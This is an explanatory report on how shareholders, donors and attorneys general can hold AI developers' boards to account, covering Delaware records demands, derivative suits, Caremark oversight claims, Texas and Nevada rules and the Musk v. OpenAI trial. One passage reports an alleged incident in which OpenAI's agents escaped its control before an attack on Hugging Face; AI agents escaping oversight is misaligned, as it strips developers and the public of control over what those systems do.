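The shareholder should ask for the first three items even if the missing test matters most. If the committee's papers mention the test, they may show that committee members knew it was unfinished. If they don't, the shareholder has a better argument for needing the September 12 email. At a public benefit corporation, the same papers could show whether directors informed themselves about the people the model might harm, which a suit over the balancing duty would need to address.

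This demand would work well at Anthropic, whose safety and risk committee belongs to the company's own board. It would work less well at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Section 220 can extend to companies that OpenAI Group controls, but not to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group. A shareholder could request any committee material that OpenAI Group's board received before making a decision, but would have no right to the committee's own minutes.

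## Shareholder and member suits on the company's behalf

A shareholder who inspects company records and finds that directors ignored a warning still needs a legal claim. If the company suffered the harm, the claim is derivative, meaning the shareholder has to sue on the company's behalf in place of the board. A derivative suit can give the shareholder access to staff emails and sworn testimony, but usually only after a judge has found that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue.

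### Getting past the board

A derivative plaintiff must have owned shares when the disputed conduct took place. A plaintiff who sells the shares before the case ends, or loses them in a merger, usually loses the right to continue the suit.

The plaintiff can start by demanding that the board sue those responsible. But if the directors refuse, a Delaware court presumes they did so in good faith. It also treats a shareholder's demand as a concession that the board could consider it impartially. Most plaintiffs therefore make no demand and argue that one would have been futile.

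The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a 2021 case about Facebook. The court asks three questions about each director:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

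If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder can sue without making a demand. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a case about Boeing's aircraft, explains that a court applies the test claim by claim and director by director.

Suppose an AI developer with seven directors released a model without a legally required test. The chief executive, who sits on the board, received a large bonus for launching on time. Two other directors knew that the test was missing and did nothing, and a fourth earns a living from the chief executive's private foundation. Four conflicted directors out of seven are enough to let a shareholder sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board. If the fourth director had no such tie, that director and the remaining three could decide whether the company should sue, and the shareholder's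 case would probably fail.

### When the plaintiff can compel evidence

Defendants usually respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but those allegations have to be specific, and the plaintiff can't use discovery to find facts showing that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Shareholders therefore rely on press reports, official findings and any books and records they obtained before suing.

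Boeing's shareholders used company records to write 95 pages of allegations about warnings to the board. But Zurn could also read the rest of those records. The shareholders cited a December 2022 presentation that rated staffing and quality as risks to the 737 MAX's production rate. Zurn pointed out that the same presentation showed that managers had delayed their production targets by months.

If the judge denies the motion, discovery normally begins. The plaintiff can then, for the first time in the suit, compel the company to hand over emails and make directors and engineers testify under oath. Until then, a shareholder can usually compel evidence only through a court order under Section 220, which mostly covers formal board records.

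Reaching this stage can take a long time. A panel blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024. The lead plaintiffs sued in Delaware in February 2025, after a federal judge in Virginia sent their oversight claims there. Zurn dismissed the case before discovery in August 2026, 18 months after they sued.

### Special litigation committees and settlements

A company can try to regain control of a suit by appointing a special litigation committee, made up of directors with no stake in the dispute. The board may add new directors to serve on it. The committee investigates the claims and decides whether the company should pursue them, settle them or ask the court to dismiss them. Courts usually pause the case during the investigation, so a plaintiff who has just won the right to discovery may wait months to begin it.

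If the committee asks for dismissal, a Delaware court applies the two-step test from *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). First, the committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions. The plaintiff can obtain limited discovery on these points. Second, the judge may use their own business judgment to decide whether dismissal would serve the company.

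A special litigation committee therefore has to defend its work in a way that OpenAI's committee did not have to after WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal. It normally submits a written report, and the plaintiff can question its members about whom they interviewed and what they left out. That report might be useful to someone trying to establish what happened at an AI developer, even if the suit fails.

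Many cases that survive a motion to dismiss end in a settlement, which the court must approve. Any money goes to the company, less the fees the court awards to the plaintiff's lawyers. A settlement can also require changes in governance. Law360's *Virgin Galactic's $2.8M Shareholder Deal Gets Final OK* describes a settlement of claims that the space tourism company's founder, Richard Branson, and others had tried to cover up design flaws in its rocket ships. The company received nearly $2.8 million and agreed to appoint a chief compliance officer. But after a settlement, the court normally has no reason to decide whether the allegations were true, and documents from discovery may remain confidential.

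### The oversight claim

Shareholders who accuse directors of ignoring a danger usually bring a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case. Directors can be liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it or respond to its warnings.

Both branches require bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty. This makes the claim hard to win, since even gross negligence isn't enough, but it also means the usual charter protection against damages does not apply.

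*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, is the leading example of the first branch. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems to it. The shareholder who sued had first obtained the company's records and could show that the board's minutes recorded no such discussions. The court let the case go ahead because food safety was central to the business and the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

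Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had failed to set up oversight of aircraft safety, with no committee responsible for it and no regular process for discussing it. They also alleged that the directors had failed to act on a warning sign when they accepted management's assurances after the first crash. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, payable to the company, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

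These reforms helped the board when shareholders sued again over the 2024 accident. Workers had removed four bolts from a panel called a door plug and failed to put them back. The plane landed safely, with eight minor injuries. Regulators later identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, and the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken an agreement it made after the crashes. But Zurn found no sign of bad faith. The safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board had discussed safety at every meeting.

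Zurn also decided that the shareholders had treated too many routine reports as "red flags", meaning warnings that directors can't ignore in good faith. Some of these reports concerned employees who certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, and in 2023 managers told the board that the problem had not meaningfully improved. Zurn did not count this as a red flag, because the managers had investigated the causes and were training staff. An AI developer's directors could probably make the same argument if they heard that teams kept signing off unfinished safety tests but managers were working on the problem.

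A red flag must also concern the problem that caused the harm, and the directors must have seen the flag. Boeing's directors knew that the aviation regulator had sent the company formal notices, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about.

The decision may make *Caremark* claims harder to bring. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) contrasts it with *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In *Brewer*, the head of the same court counted a former executive's complaint as a red flag and found that several lesser warnings could together amount to one. The bank's directors had not ignored the problem, but they took a year and a half to end illegal practices, partly to plan how to replace the revenue. The judge found this delay enough to infer bad faith.

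The directors of an AI company might learn that a model on sale lacks a legally required safeguard. If they order an immediate fix and it fails, they resemble Boeing's board. If they leave the model on sale until its successor can replace the income, they are closer to the directors of Regions Bank.

Officers can face oversight claims too, and Boeing's shareholders sued 13 of the company's officers. But shareholders must still show that asking the board to sue would be futile. If a head of research hid a failed test from an independent board, the board would decide whether the company should sue that person.

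### Whether a broken safety policy is enough

Breaking a voluntary safety policy is probably not enough for a *Caremark* claim. Zurn distinguished business risks, which directors have wide discretion to accept, from legal duties, which they may not knowingly ignore. Zurn also quoted a 2022 ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. Directors who let managers skip a voluntary test to match a competitor's launch date have taken a business risk, even if a reckless one.

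The policy could still be useful evidence. A developer that has published warnings about catastrophic misuse can't easily argue that such misuse was a minor concern. If its board had no way of learning about test results, a shareholder could compare that board to Blue Bell's. But Blue Bell also had to obey food safety regulations, so *Marchand* does not settle whether the first branch covers a danger that no law regulates. Zurn's description of a red flag leaves some room to argue that oversight duties extend to such dangers, because it includes signs that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma".

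New AI safety statutes strengthen the claim by turning some voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. Directors who knowingly let managers disregard the framework can no longer describe this as only a business risk. A shareholder would still have to show that the directors knew, and that the framework clearly required the step managers skipped.

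The amount at stake may also be small, because a derivative suit recovers the company's losses and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Directors could be liable for much more if the missing safeguard leads to large damages or lost business.

OpenAI's memorandum with California creates another set of definite obligations, as Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department did. Boeing's shareholders alleged a breach of that agreement, but their case failed because they lacked facts showing that directors had knowingly neglected the company's obligations.

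The Hugging Face attack shows how difficult this would be at OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs might amount to bad faith, but only if the directors themselves did it, and missing them suggests carelessness. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it did not realise it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

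If that is true, the directors have a good defense against a claim based on red flags. A shareholder might instead ask whether OpenAI Group's board had any system for hearing about escapes. The directors would point to the Safety and Security Committee, and the shareholder could reply that the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Even so, the committee's regular work would make it hard to prove that the directors had made no effort.

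### Suits against directors over AI

Two derivative suits filed in 2026 accuse the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of poor oversight. Phil Rosen, a shareholder, filed one on November 11 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). He alleges that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 12 other directors and officers let Google train AI on pirated books, copied music and images, and recordings of people's voices. The summary in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

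Rosen claims the defendants breached their fiduciary duties, profited unjustly and broke federal rules on what companies must tell shareholders before votes. The suit seeks damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board monitors legal compliance. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risks. As of November 29, Alphabet had not responded and no court had tested the allegations.

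Rosen's case is about copyright and privacy, not whether Google's models are dangerous. This may help Rosen, because copyright and privacy both involve legal duties. But many of the creators' lawsuits are unresolved, and being sued does not prove that a company broke the law. Rosen also has to show that asking the board to sue would be futile under Delaware's test, since Alphabet is a Delaware corporation. The complaint names ten directors, so if they make up the whole board, Rosen needs to disqualify five from considering that request.

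The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System has sued Alphabet's directors and officers in the same federal court over repeated violations of users' privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint cites earlier sanctions, record penalties over children's data on YouTube, and more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general. A board that has seen regulators punish similar conduct will find it harder to claim it had no warning. The same will be true of an AI developer's directors if the company repeats a failure that regulators have already penalised.

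In *Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund v. Musk*, filed in Delaware's Court of Chancery in June 2024, Tesla shareholders accused Elon Musk of disloyalty for founding xAI as a competitor and diverting staff and scarce AI chips from Tesla to it. They also sued the directors for letting this happen, and asked the court to make Musk give Tesla his stake in xAI. There appears to be no public report of a final judgment. Because Musk allegedly gained personally, the futility test would depend largely on how independent the other directors were. Discovery could reveal a good deal about how xAI acquired its chips and staff, but probably little about whether it tested its models.

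There also appears to be no public report of a derivative suit against OpenAI's directors. Musk's case against the company was not derivative, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists its claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. If California's suit proves expensive, OpenAI Group's shareholders will have a loss to sue over. Section 367 requires a 2% stake for a suit over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. An ordinary oversight claim probably does not need that stake, though OpenAI could argue that a complaint about public safety is really about balancing.

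### Suits by members of an LLC

Members of a Delaware LLC who want to sue on its behalf face similar conditions. Under the LLC statute, they must show that those in control have refused to bring the claim or would probably refuse if asked. They must explain this in detail, and they must generally have been members when the events at issue took place.

The statute also lets an assignee sue, meaning someone who has acquired a member's economic rights without becoming a member. This right might help employees with profit units who lack a member's right to information, but an employee who received units directly from the company might not count as an assignee. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *CML V, LLC v. Bax* (2011) that creditors cannot sue on an LLC's behalf, even if it is insolvent.

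The main obstacle is usually the operating agreement, which may have eliminated the duties a member would sue over and left only the agreement itself to enforce. At OpenAI before October 2025, a member suing under the clause that put the mission ahead of profit would have had to show that the breach cost the company money. That might have been impossible if the breach was a rushed launch that made a profit.

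Delaware's Court of Chancery generally expects plaintiffs to bring claims for breach of fiduciary duty within three years, so a suit over the events of November 2023 is probably too late unless someone concealed the facts.

### How the state of incorporation changes the rules

The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs its directors' duties and its shareholders' right to sue on its behalf, even if its offices are elsewhere. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, but Elon Musk's companies have either moved their incorporation to Texas and Nevada or were first incorporated there.

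| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | None, except for certain claims at public benefit corporations | A listed company may set one of up to 3% | None |
| Demand on the board | Required unless futile | Always required | Required unless futile |
| Who can inspect records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Shareholders with a proper purpose who own 5% or have held shares for six months | Holders of 15% for financial records; holders of 5%, or of any shares for six months, for a few basic documents |
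| Access to emails | Rare | Only if the email itself carries out a corporate action | Not part of the inspection right |
| What makes directors liable for damages | Usually disloyalty or bad faith | At a listed company, fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's powers or knowing violations of law | Fraud, intentional misconduct or knowing violations of law |

In 2025, Texas adopted the limit on emails and the option for companies to set an ownership threshold of up to 3%. Unlisted companies with at least 500 shareholders can also opt in to the threshold. Tesla, which had moved from Delaware to Texas the year before, adopted the full 3% in May 2025. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock, so most pension funds could not sue even if they joined together.

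A Texas shareholder who meets the threshold must send the board a written demand and wait 90 days before suing, unless the board rejects the demand sooner or waiting would cause the company irreparable harm. If independent directors then investigate and conclude in good faith that the suit is not in the company's best interests, the court must dismiss it. The judge cannot apply the court's own business judgment, as the second step in *Zapata* allows.

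Nevada's rules make it hard for shareholders to gather evidence before suing. Even someone with 15% of the shares can inspect only financial records, and that right does not apply to a listed company that files its required reports with the federal securities regulator. A shareholder investigating a skipped safety test would therefore have no statutory right to the board's minutes.

Shareholders may also struggle to find out why a company moved to another state. Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that a shareholder investigating The Trade Desk's move from Delaware to Nevada sought directors' emails and lost in June 2026.

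SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became a Texas corporation in February 2024 and acquired xAI, a Nevada corporation, in February 2026. Texas law therefore governs the duties of SpaceX's directors, and Nevada law governs those of xAI's directors as long as xAI remains a Nevada company. SpaceX's bylaws or certificate of formation determine whether a shareholder needs a minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf. A 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that press reports gave the combined company.

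The acquisition probably also ended former xAI shareholders' right to sue on xAI's behalf, because they exchanged their shares for SpaceX stock. Someone who now suspects that xAI broke a safety law would have to sue as a SpaceX shareholder. They could either sue SpaceX's directors for failing to oversee xAI or, if the court allowed it, enforce xAI's own claim through its parent company. They could ask SpaceX for board minutes after holding its shares for six months. But if xAI's managers never told SpaceX's board about the problem, the minutes would contain no record of it.

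## Suing over a charitable promise: Musk v. OpenAI

Hardly anyone outside a charity's board can bring a derivative suit on its behalf, so the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing its purpose. California also allows some private people to sue, and Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, tried to sue it on that basis. He lost, but the case revealed emails, private notes and sworn testimony that the public would probably not have seen otherwise.

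### Who may sue besides the state

Section 5142 of the state's corporations law, which FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code* reproduces, lets the following sue over a breach of charitable trust:

- the charity itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer or director;
- someone with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets, such as a donor who can reclaim a gift if the charity misuses it;
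- the attorney general, or a person with "relator status", which is the attorney general's permission to bring the case.

Giving money does not by itself put a donor on this list. Private plaintiffs without relator status must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

Stricter rules apply to suits over self-dealing, where a director has a financial interest in the charity's transactions. They give donors no right to sue, and a private plaintiff must make the attorney general a party. A court can also remove a director for dishonesty or gross abuse of authority, but only if another director, a group of members or the attorney general asks.

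The California Supreme Court explained the reasons for limiting these suits in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964). Three of the college's trustees accused the other 23 of turning it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had decided not to sue, and argued that nobody else could. The court reasoned that the attorney general represents the people a charity benefits because they are usually too indefinite a group to enforce its purpose themselves, and that restricting other suits protects charities from harassment. But the attorney general may not know what is happening inside a charity or have time to pursue it, while trustees are few and well placed to find out, so the court let the three trustees sue.

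Traynor also rejected the attorney general's reason for staying out, that the changes would not harm the public. A charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would also do good. By this reasoning, OpenAI could not defend departing from its purpose just by pointing to how much money its nonprofit now has for other causes.

A director who sues may also lose their seat. Debra Turner sued four fellow directors of a charitable foundation over a legal settlement, and nobody renominated her at the next board election. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) held that she could continue the case, because otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a suit by removing the plaintiff from the board. Shareholders who sell their stock usually have no such protection. If Helen Toner had sued before leaving OpenAI's board in November 2023, she could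 probably have relied on the same rule, even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. The judge in Musk's case applied section 5142 to OpenAI because it had built up its charitable assets in California and operated there.

### The first suits and the failed injunction

Musk first sued in California state court in early 2024, mainly claiming that Altman had violated the charitable purposes in OpenAI's charter. He dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court on August 5, 2024. He kept the charity claim but added others under antitrust, securities and racketeering law (Piedmont Exedra, *Injunction malfunction*, 2025). By November the complaint contained 26 claims, and Musk had added xAI and former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. He also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to attempts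 to make him a plaintiff.

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps things as they are until trial. To get one, he normally had to show that he would probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. He wanted the court to stop OpenAI from:

- discouraging its investors from funding competitors;
- sharing directors or sensitive information with Microsoft;
- converting to a for-profit company;
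- doing business with companies in which the defendants had a material financial interest.

In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge hearing the case in Northern California, refused all four requests. The evidence about investors consisted mainly of three news articles, and xAI could not produce a statement from any investor. The court gave the articles little weight, although press reports can help a shareholder obtain company records in Delaware. The self-dealing claim failed because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of the nonprofit.

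The request to stop the conversion came closer to succeeding. Musk had emails about OpenAI's charitable aims but no contract. At the hearing, the judge remarked that tens of millions of dollars was a lot to give "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). She called Musk's chances of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But she agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to turn a charity into a for-profit business would cause irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial of that claim in the fall of 2025.

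The trial began in April 2026, six months after OpenAI had completed its restructuring, so a win for Musk would have required the court to undo the conversion rather than prevent it.

### Whether a donor could enforce OpenAI's purpose

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, which lets a court decide a claim without a trial if the important facts are undisputed. It argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

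The standing question depended partly on whether California courts follow the 1959 or 2012 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that judges often follow. The 1959 edition said that a person who creates a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it on that basis alone, but the 2012 edition says they can. OpenAI argued that California had not adopted the change, but the judge found that the state's courts relied on the newer edition. She also cited a case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. When the university failed to appoint someone qualified, a California court let the donor sue.

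Musk had donated through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money but can recommend which charities receive it. OpenAI argued that this had ended Musk's legal interest. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the funds had followed his advice to give to OpenAI, and the opposite rule would stop many donors from enforcing charitable trusts.

Musk still had to prove that a trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, but a gift for a specific purpose can. Musk said he had given on two conditions: that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning it would share its technology publicly. OpenAI considered the money a general gift. The judge left that question for the trial.

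Other courts don't have to follow one federal judge's view of a donor's standing under California law. A donor who wants an AI developer to keep a safety commitment would be safer with a written gift agreement that states the commitment and reserves a right to enforce it, because Section 5142 expressly covers people with a contractual interest.

### The trial and the time limits

Gonzalez Rogers had split the case in two and postponed the antitrust claims. When the trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, Musk was accusing OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit gained at someone else's expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them breach their duties.

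Musk changed the remedies he sought shortly before the trial. OpenAI (2026) complained that in January he had sought only a payment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit to himself. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that he was now asking for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

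Undoing OpenAI's deals would have been difficult even if Musk had won. Under section 5142, a court can't cancel a contract if one of the parties gave something of value in good faith, without knowing that a trust restricted the assets. Microsoft's knowledge of OpenAI's promises to donors could therefore have affected the remedy as well as Microsoft's liability.

The judge planned to hear evidence about remedies separately, without the jury. Even on liability, the nine jurors were only advisory. Federal judges can use an advisory jury when the parties have no right to a jury trial, and the judge then makes the final decision.

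OpenAI's main defense was the statute of limitations, the deadline for filing a claim. The American Bazaar listed the cut-off date for each one:

| Claim | Time allowed | Too late if the claim arose before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Microsoft's alleged assistance | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

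The first two dates are counted back from the day Musk filed the federal suit, and the third from the day he added Microsoft. But the limitations period starts only when a plaintiff discovers, or should have discovered, the wrong, so the outcome depended on what Musk knew and when.

OpenAI had a good deal of evidence that Musk knew early. He had testified before the trial that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed one of OpenAI's models, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

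Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and reassured him along the way. He argued that he could not have known the full extent of the change until January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion. This argument had some support. Altman wrote in a March 2019 message about the capped-profit company that investors "should never expect a profit", and Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that he told Musk how high the cap was.

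On May 18, the jury unanimously sided with OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The judge accepted their answer and immediately dismissed the claims. Nobody decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped.

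Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said it was substantive. Savitt has a point, since the jurors had to decide what Musk knew or should have known.

Anyone who suspects a broken commitment may have to sue before they have strong evidence, because waiting for it could mean missing the time limit. Some of Musk's best evidence, including Brockman's private notes, came from discovery, so he could get it only by suing.

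Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported on May 26 that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims. There appears to be no public report of a ruling by the appeals court. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would struggle to overturn the verdict because it rested on a question of fact. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* noted that appeals courts usually defer to juries on such questions.

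### What discovery and testimony disclosed

Musk's lawyers obtained documents from OpenAI and Microsoft, and the parties showed the jury hundreds of pieces of evidence. The table lists some of the most useful for understanding OpenAI's governance. It draws on the summary judgment order, the Daily Journal's account and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

| Evidence | What it disclosed |
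|---|---|
| Founders' messages, 2015 | The founders agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. |
| Emails, September 2017 | Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. |
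| Brockman's private notes, November 2017 | Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". |
| Email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 2018 | Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. |
| Testimony on OpenAI's behalf about the capped-profit company | The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property to the company. The cap was above $250 billion. |
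| Restructuring plan shared with Microsoft, 2022 | One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. |
| Trial evidence about executives' finances | Brockman had a stake in OpenAI worth $30 billion. Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies including some that later made large deals with OpenAI. |
| Trial testimony about November 2023 | Witnesses, including former directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, spent hours on his removal and return. |

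Brockman's notes attracted the most attention. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the organisation without Musk. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. They could also be the thoughts of someone still undecided, and OpenAI did not create its capped-profit company until 16 months later. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" document in the first two weeks of testimony, so the jurors had to decide whom to believe.

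The financial documents are less ambiguous. They include the profit caps OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft, which the public had no right to see at the time:

| Microsoft's investment | Maximum return |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2019 | $20 billion |
| $2 billion, 2021 | $12 billion |
| $10 billion, 2023 | $60 billion at first, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |

After four annual increases, the last cap would have been about $124 billion. A cap that grows this fast may never take effect, which gives some support to Musk's argument that the limits were illusory.

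The evidence about 2022 also bears on how secure the nonprofit's control was. OpenAI's leaders were discussing an end to that control with their largest outside investor more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. However, discussing a plan does not mean they had decided on it, and the nonprofit still had formal control after the 2025 restructuring.

Unlike WilmerHale's review, the trial produced public testimony under oath about the events of November 2023, and opposing lawyers questioned the witnesses. Musk's lawyers used Altman's alleged lack of candour, and Microsoft's role in his return, to argue that Altman no longer served the charity's mission. A later investigator would still need to weigh the testimony.

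Discovery does not automatically make documents public. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers let the parties keep some material sealed, much of it irrelevant to the motions she was deciding, but said she would reconsider if they used it as trial exhibits. If Musk had settled before trial, less of the evidence might have become public.

### Why the trial revealed little about AI safety

Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety. According to Law360, Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject or arguing about it at length, and she did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. Outside the jury's presence, she called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit competitor. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI harming humanity,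 but that this was not that trial.

Her decision followed from the claims Musk had brought. He had to prove that OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit and open source, and neither promise depended on whether its models were safe. A company can carry out safety tests carefully or neglect them whether or not it is a nonprofit. Kolter's testimony about the Safety and Security Committee's requests to delay a model did concern safety, but the trial was not an inquiry into the committee's work or the company's testing.

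A donor who had given money specifically for safety testing could have made that evidence central to the case. The court would then have had to consider whether OpenAI had used the money as promised.

### Whether a competitor should bring such a suit

Savitt accused Musk of holding back his claims to use them "as a weapon" against a company he could not beat in the market. OpenAI could point to Musk's own conduct. The injunction he sought would have helped xAI raise money. In February 2025, while asking the court to block OpenAI's conversion, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for its assets. Gonzalez Rogers thought the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. Until shortly before the trial, Musk was also asking for the money to go to him rather than to the charity he said he was protecting.

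A competitor might also drop a strong case in return for a business concession, or pursue a weak one because the publicity hurts its rival. Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whom Goldman quoted, had long assumed that for Musk "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

But few donors, former directors or nonprofit groups could have afforded the discovery and trial preparation in this case. Musk's lawyers spent nearly two years obtaining documents from two of the world's richest technology companies, questioning their executives and preparing for a three-week trial. A competitor also has a reason to keep going when the other side resists. Traynor pointed out that an attorney general may not learn of wrongdoing or have time to pursue it, which supports letting private plaintiffs with a real connection to the charity do some of this work.

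Musk's motives are a better reason to distrust the remedies he sought than to distrust the evidence he found, because Brockman's notes and Microsoft's investment terms are equally informative whoever asked for them. But motives do affect which questions a plaintiff asks. Musk had more reason to investigate OpenAI's profits and its relationship with Microsoft than to establish who had approved a particular safety test, a question that might have invited similar scrutiny of xAI.

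A wealthy donor without a rival company would also have the resources to do this, and an attorney general can demand documents without being a donor. Relator status is a compromise in which a private plaintiff can pay for the case while the attorney general decides whether it should go ahead in the public interest. Musk and Zilis had asked Bonta for that status, but as of March 2025 he had not replied.

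## What charity regulators can demand and impose

An attorney general can demand a charity's records without being a shareholder or donor, and without filing a lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, spent more than a year reviewing its restructuring and obtained regular meetings, advance notice of certain decisions and a list of commitments. They can use these to keep asking questions, but they don't have to tell the public what they learn.

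### Why the state represents a charity's beneficiaries

A private trust is generally valid only if it has beneficiaries who can hold the trustees to their duties. A charity's beneficiaries are usually too indefinite a group to do this, as the *Holt* decision noted, so English courts let the attorney general represent the public. This extended the king's duty to protect subjects who could not defend themselves. American states inherited the role, according to a draft summary of charity law excerpted on The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute website. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries its attorney general represents as "all of humanity".

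Much of this work is routine. Stephen Marks was the only director of his family's foundation when he died in 2022. His widow, Mary Marks, apparently then made about $80,000 of donations in its name, and later asked a Delaware court to backdate her election as director to cover them. The foundation had no members who might object, but the attorney general, who accepted her appointment, opposed the earlier date. Wright (2026) ruled against backdating the election in *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*.

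The draft summary also says that an attorney general does not run the charity and can't override its directors' judgment on matters within their discretion. If OpenAI's directors studied a model's test results and reasonably allowed its release, an attorney general couldn't overrule them just because she would have waited. Her formal power is to bring the matter to court. But attorneys general increasingly use informal pressure to influence how charities govern themselves, with OpenAI's restructuring a prominent example.

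### Powers in California and Delaware

California has detailed charity statutes, while Delaware relies mainly on its attorney general's general powers.

| Power | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Register charities and collect their reports | Government Code §§ 12584 to 12586 | No general register |
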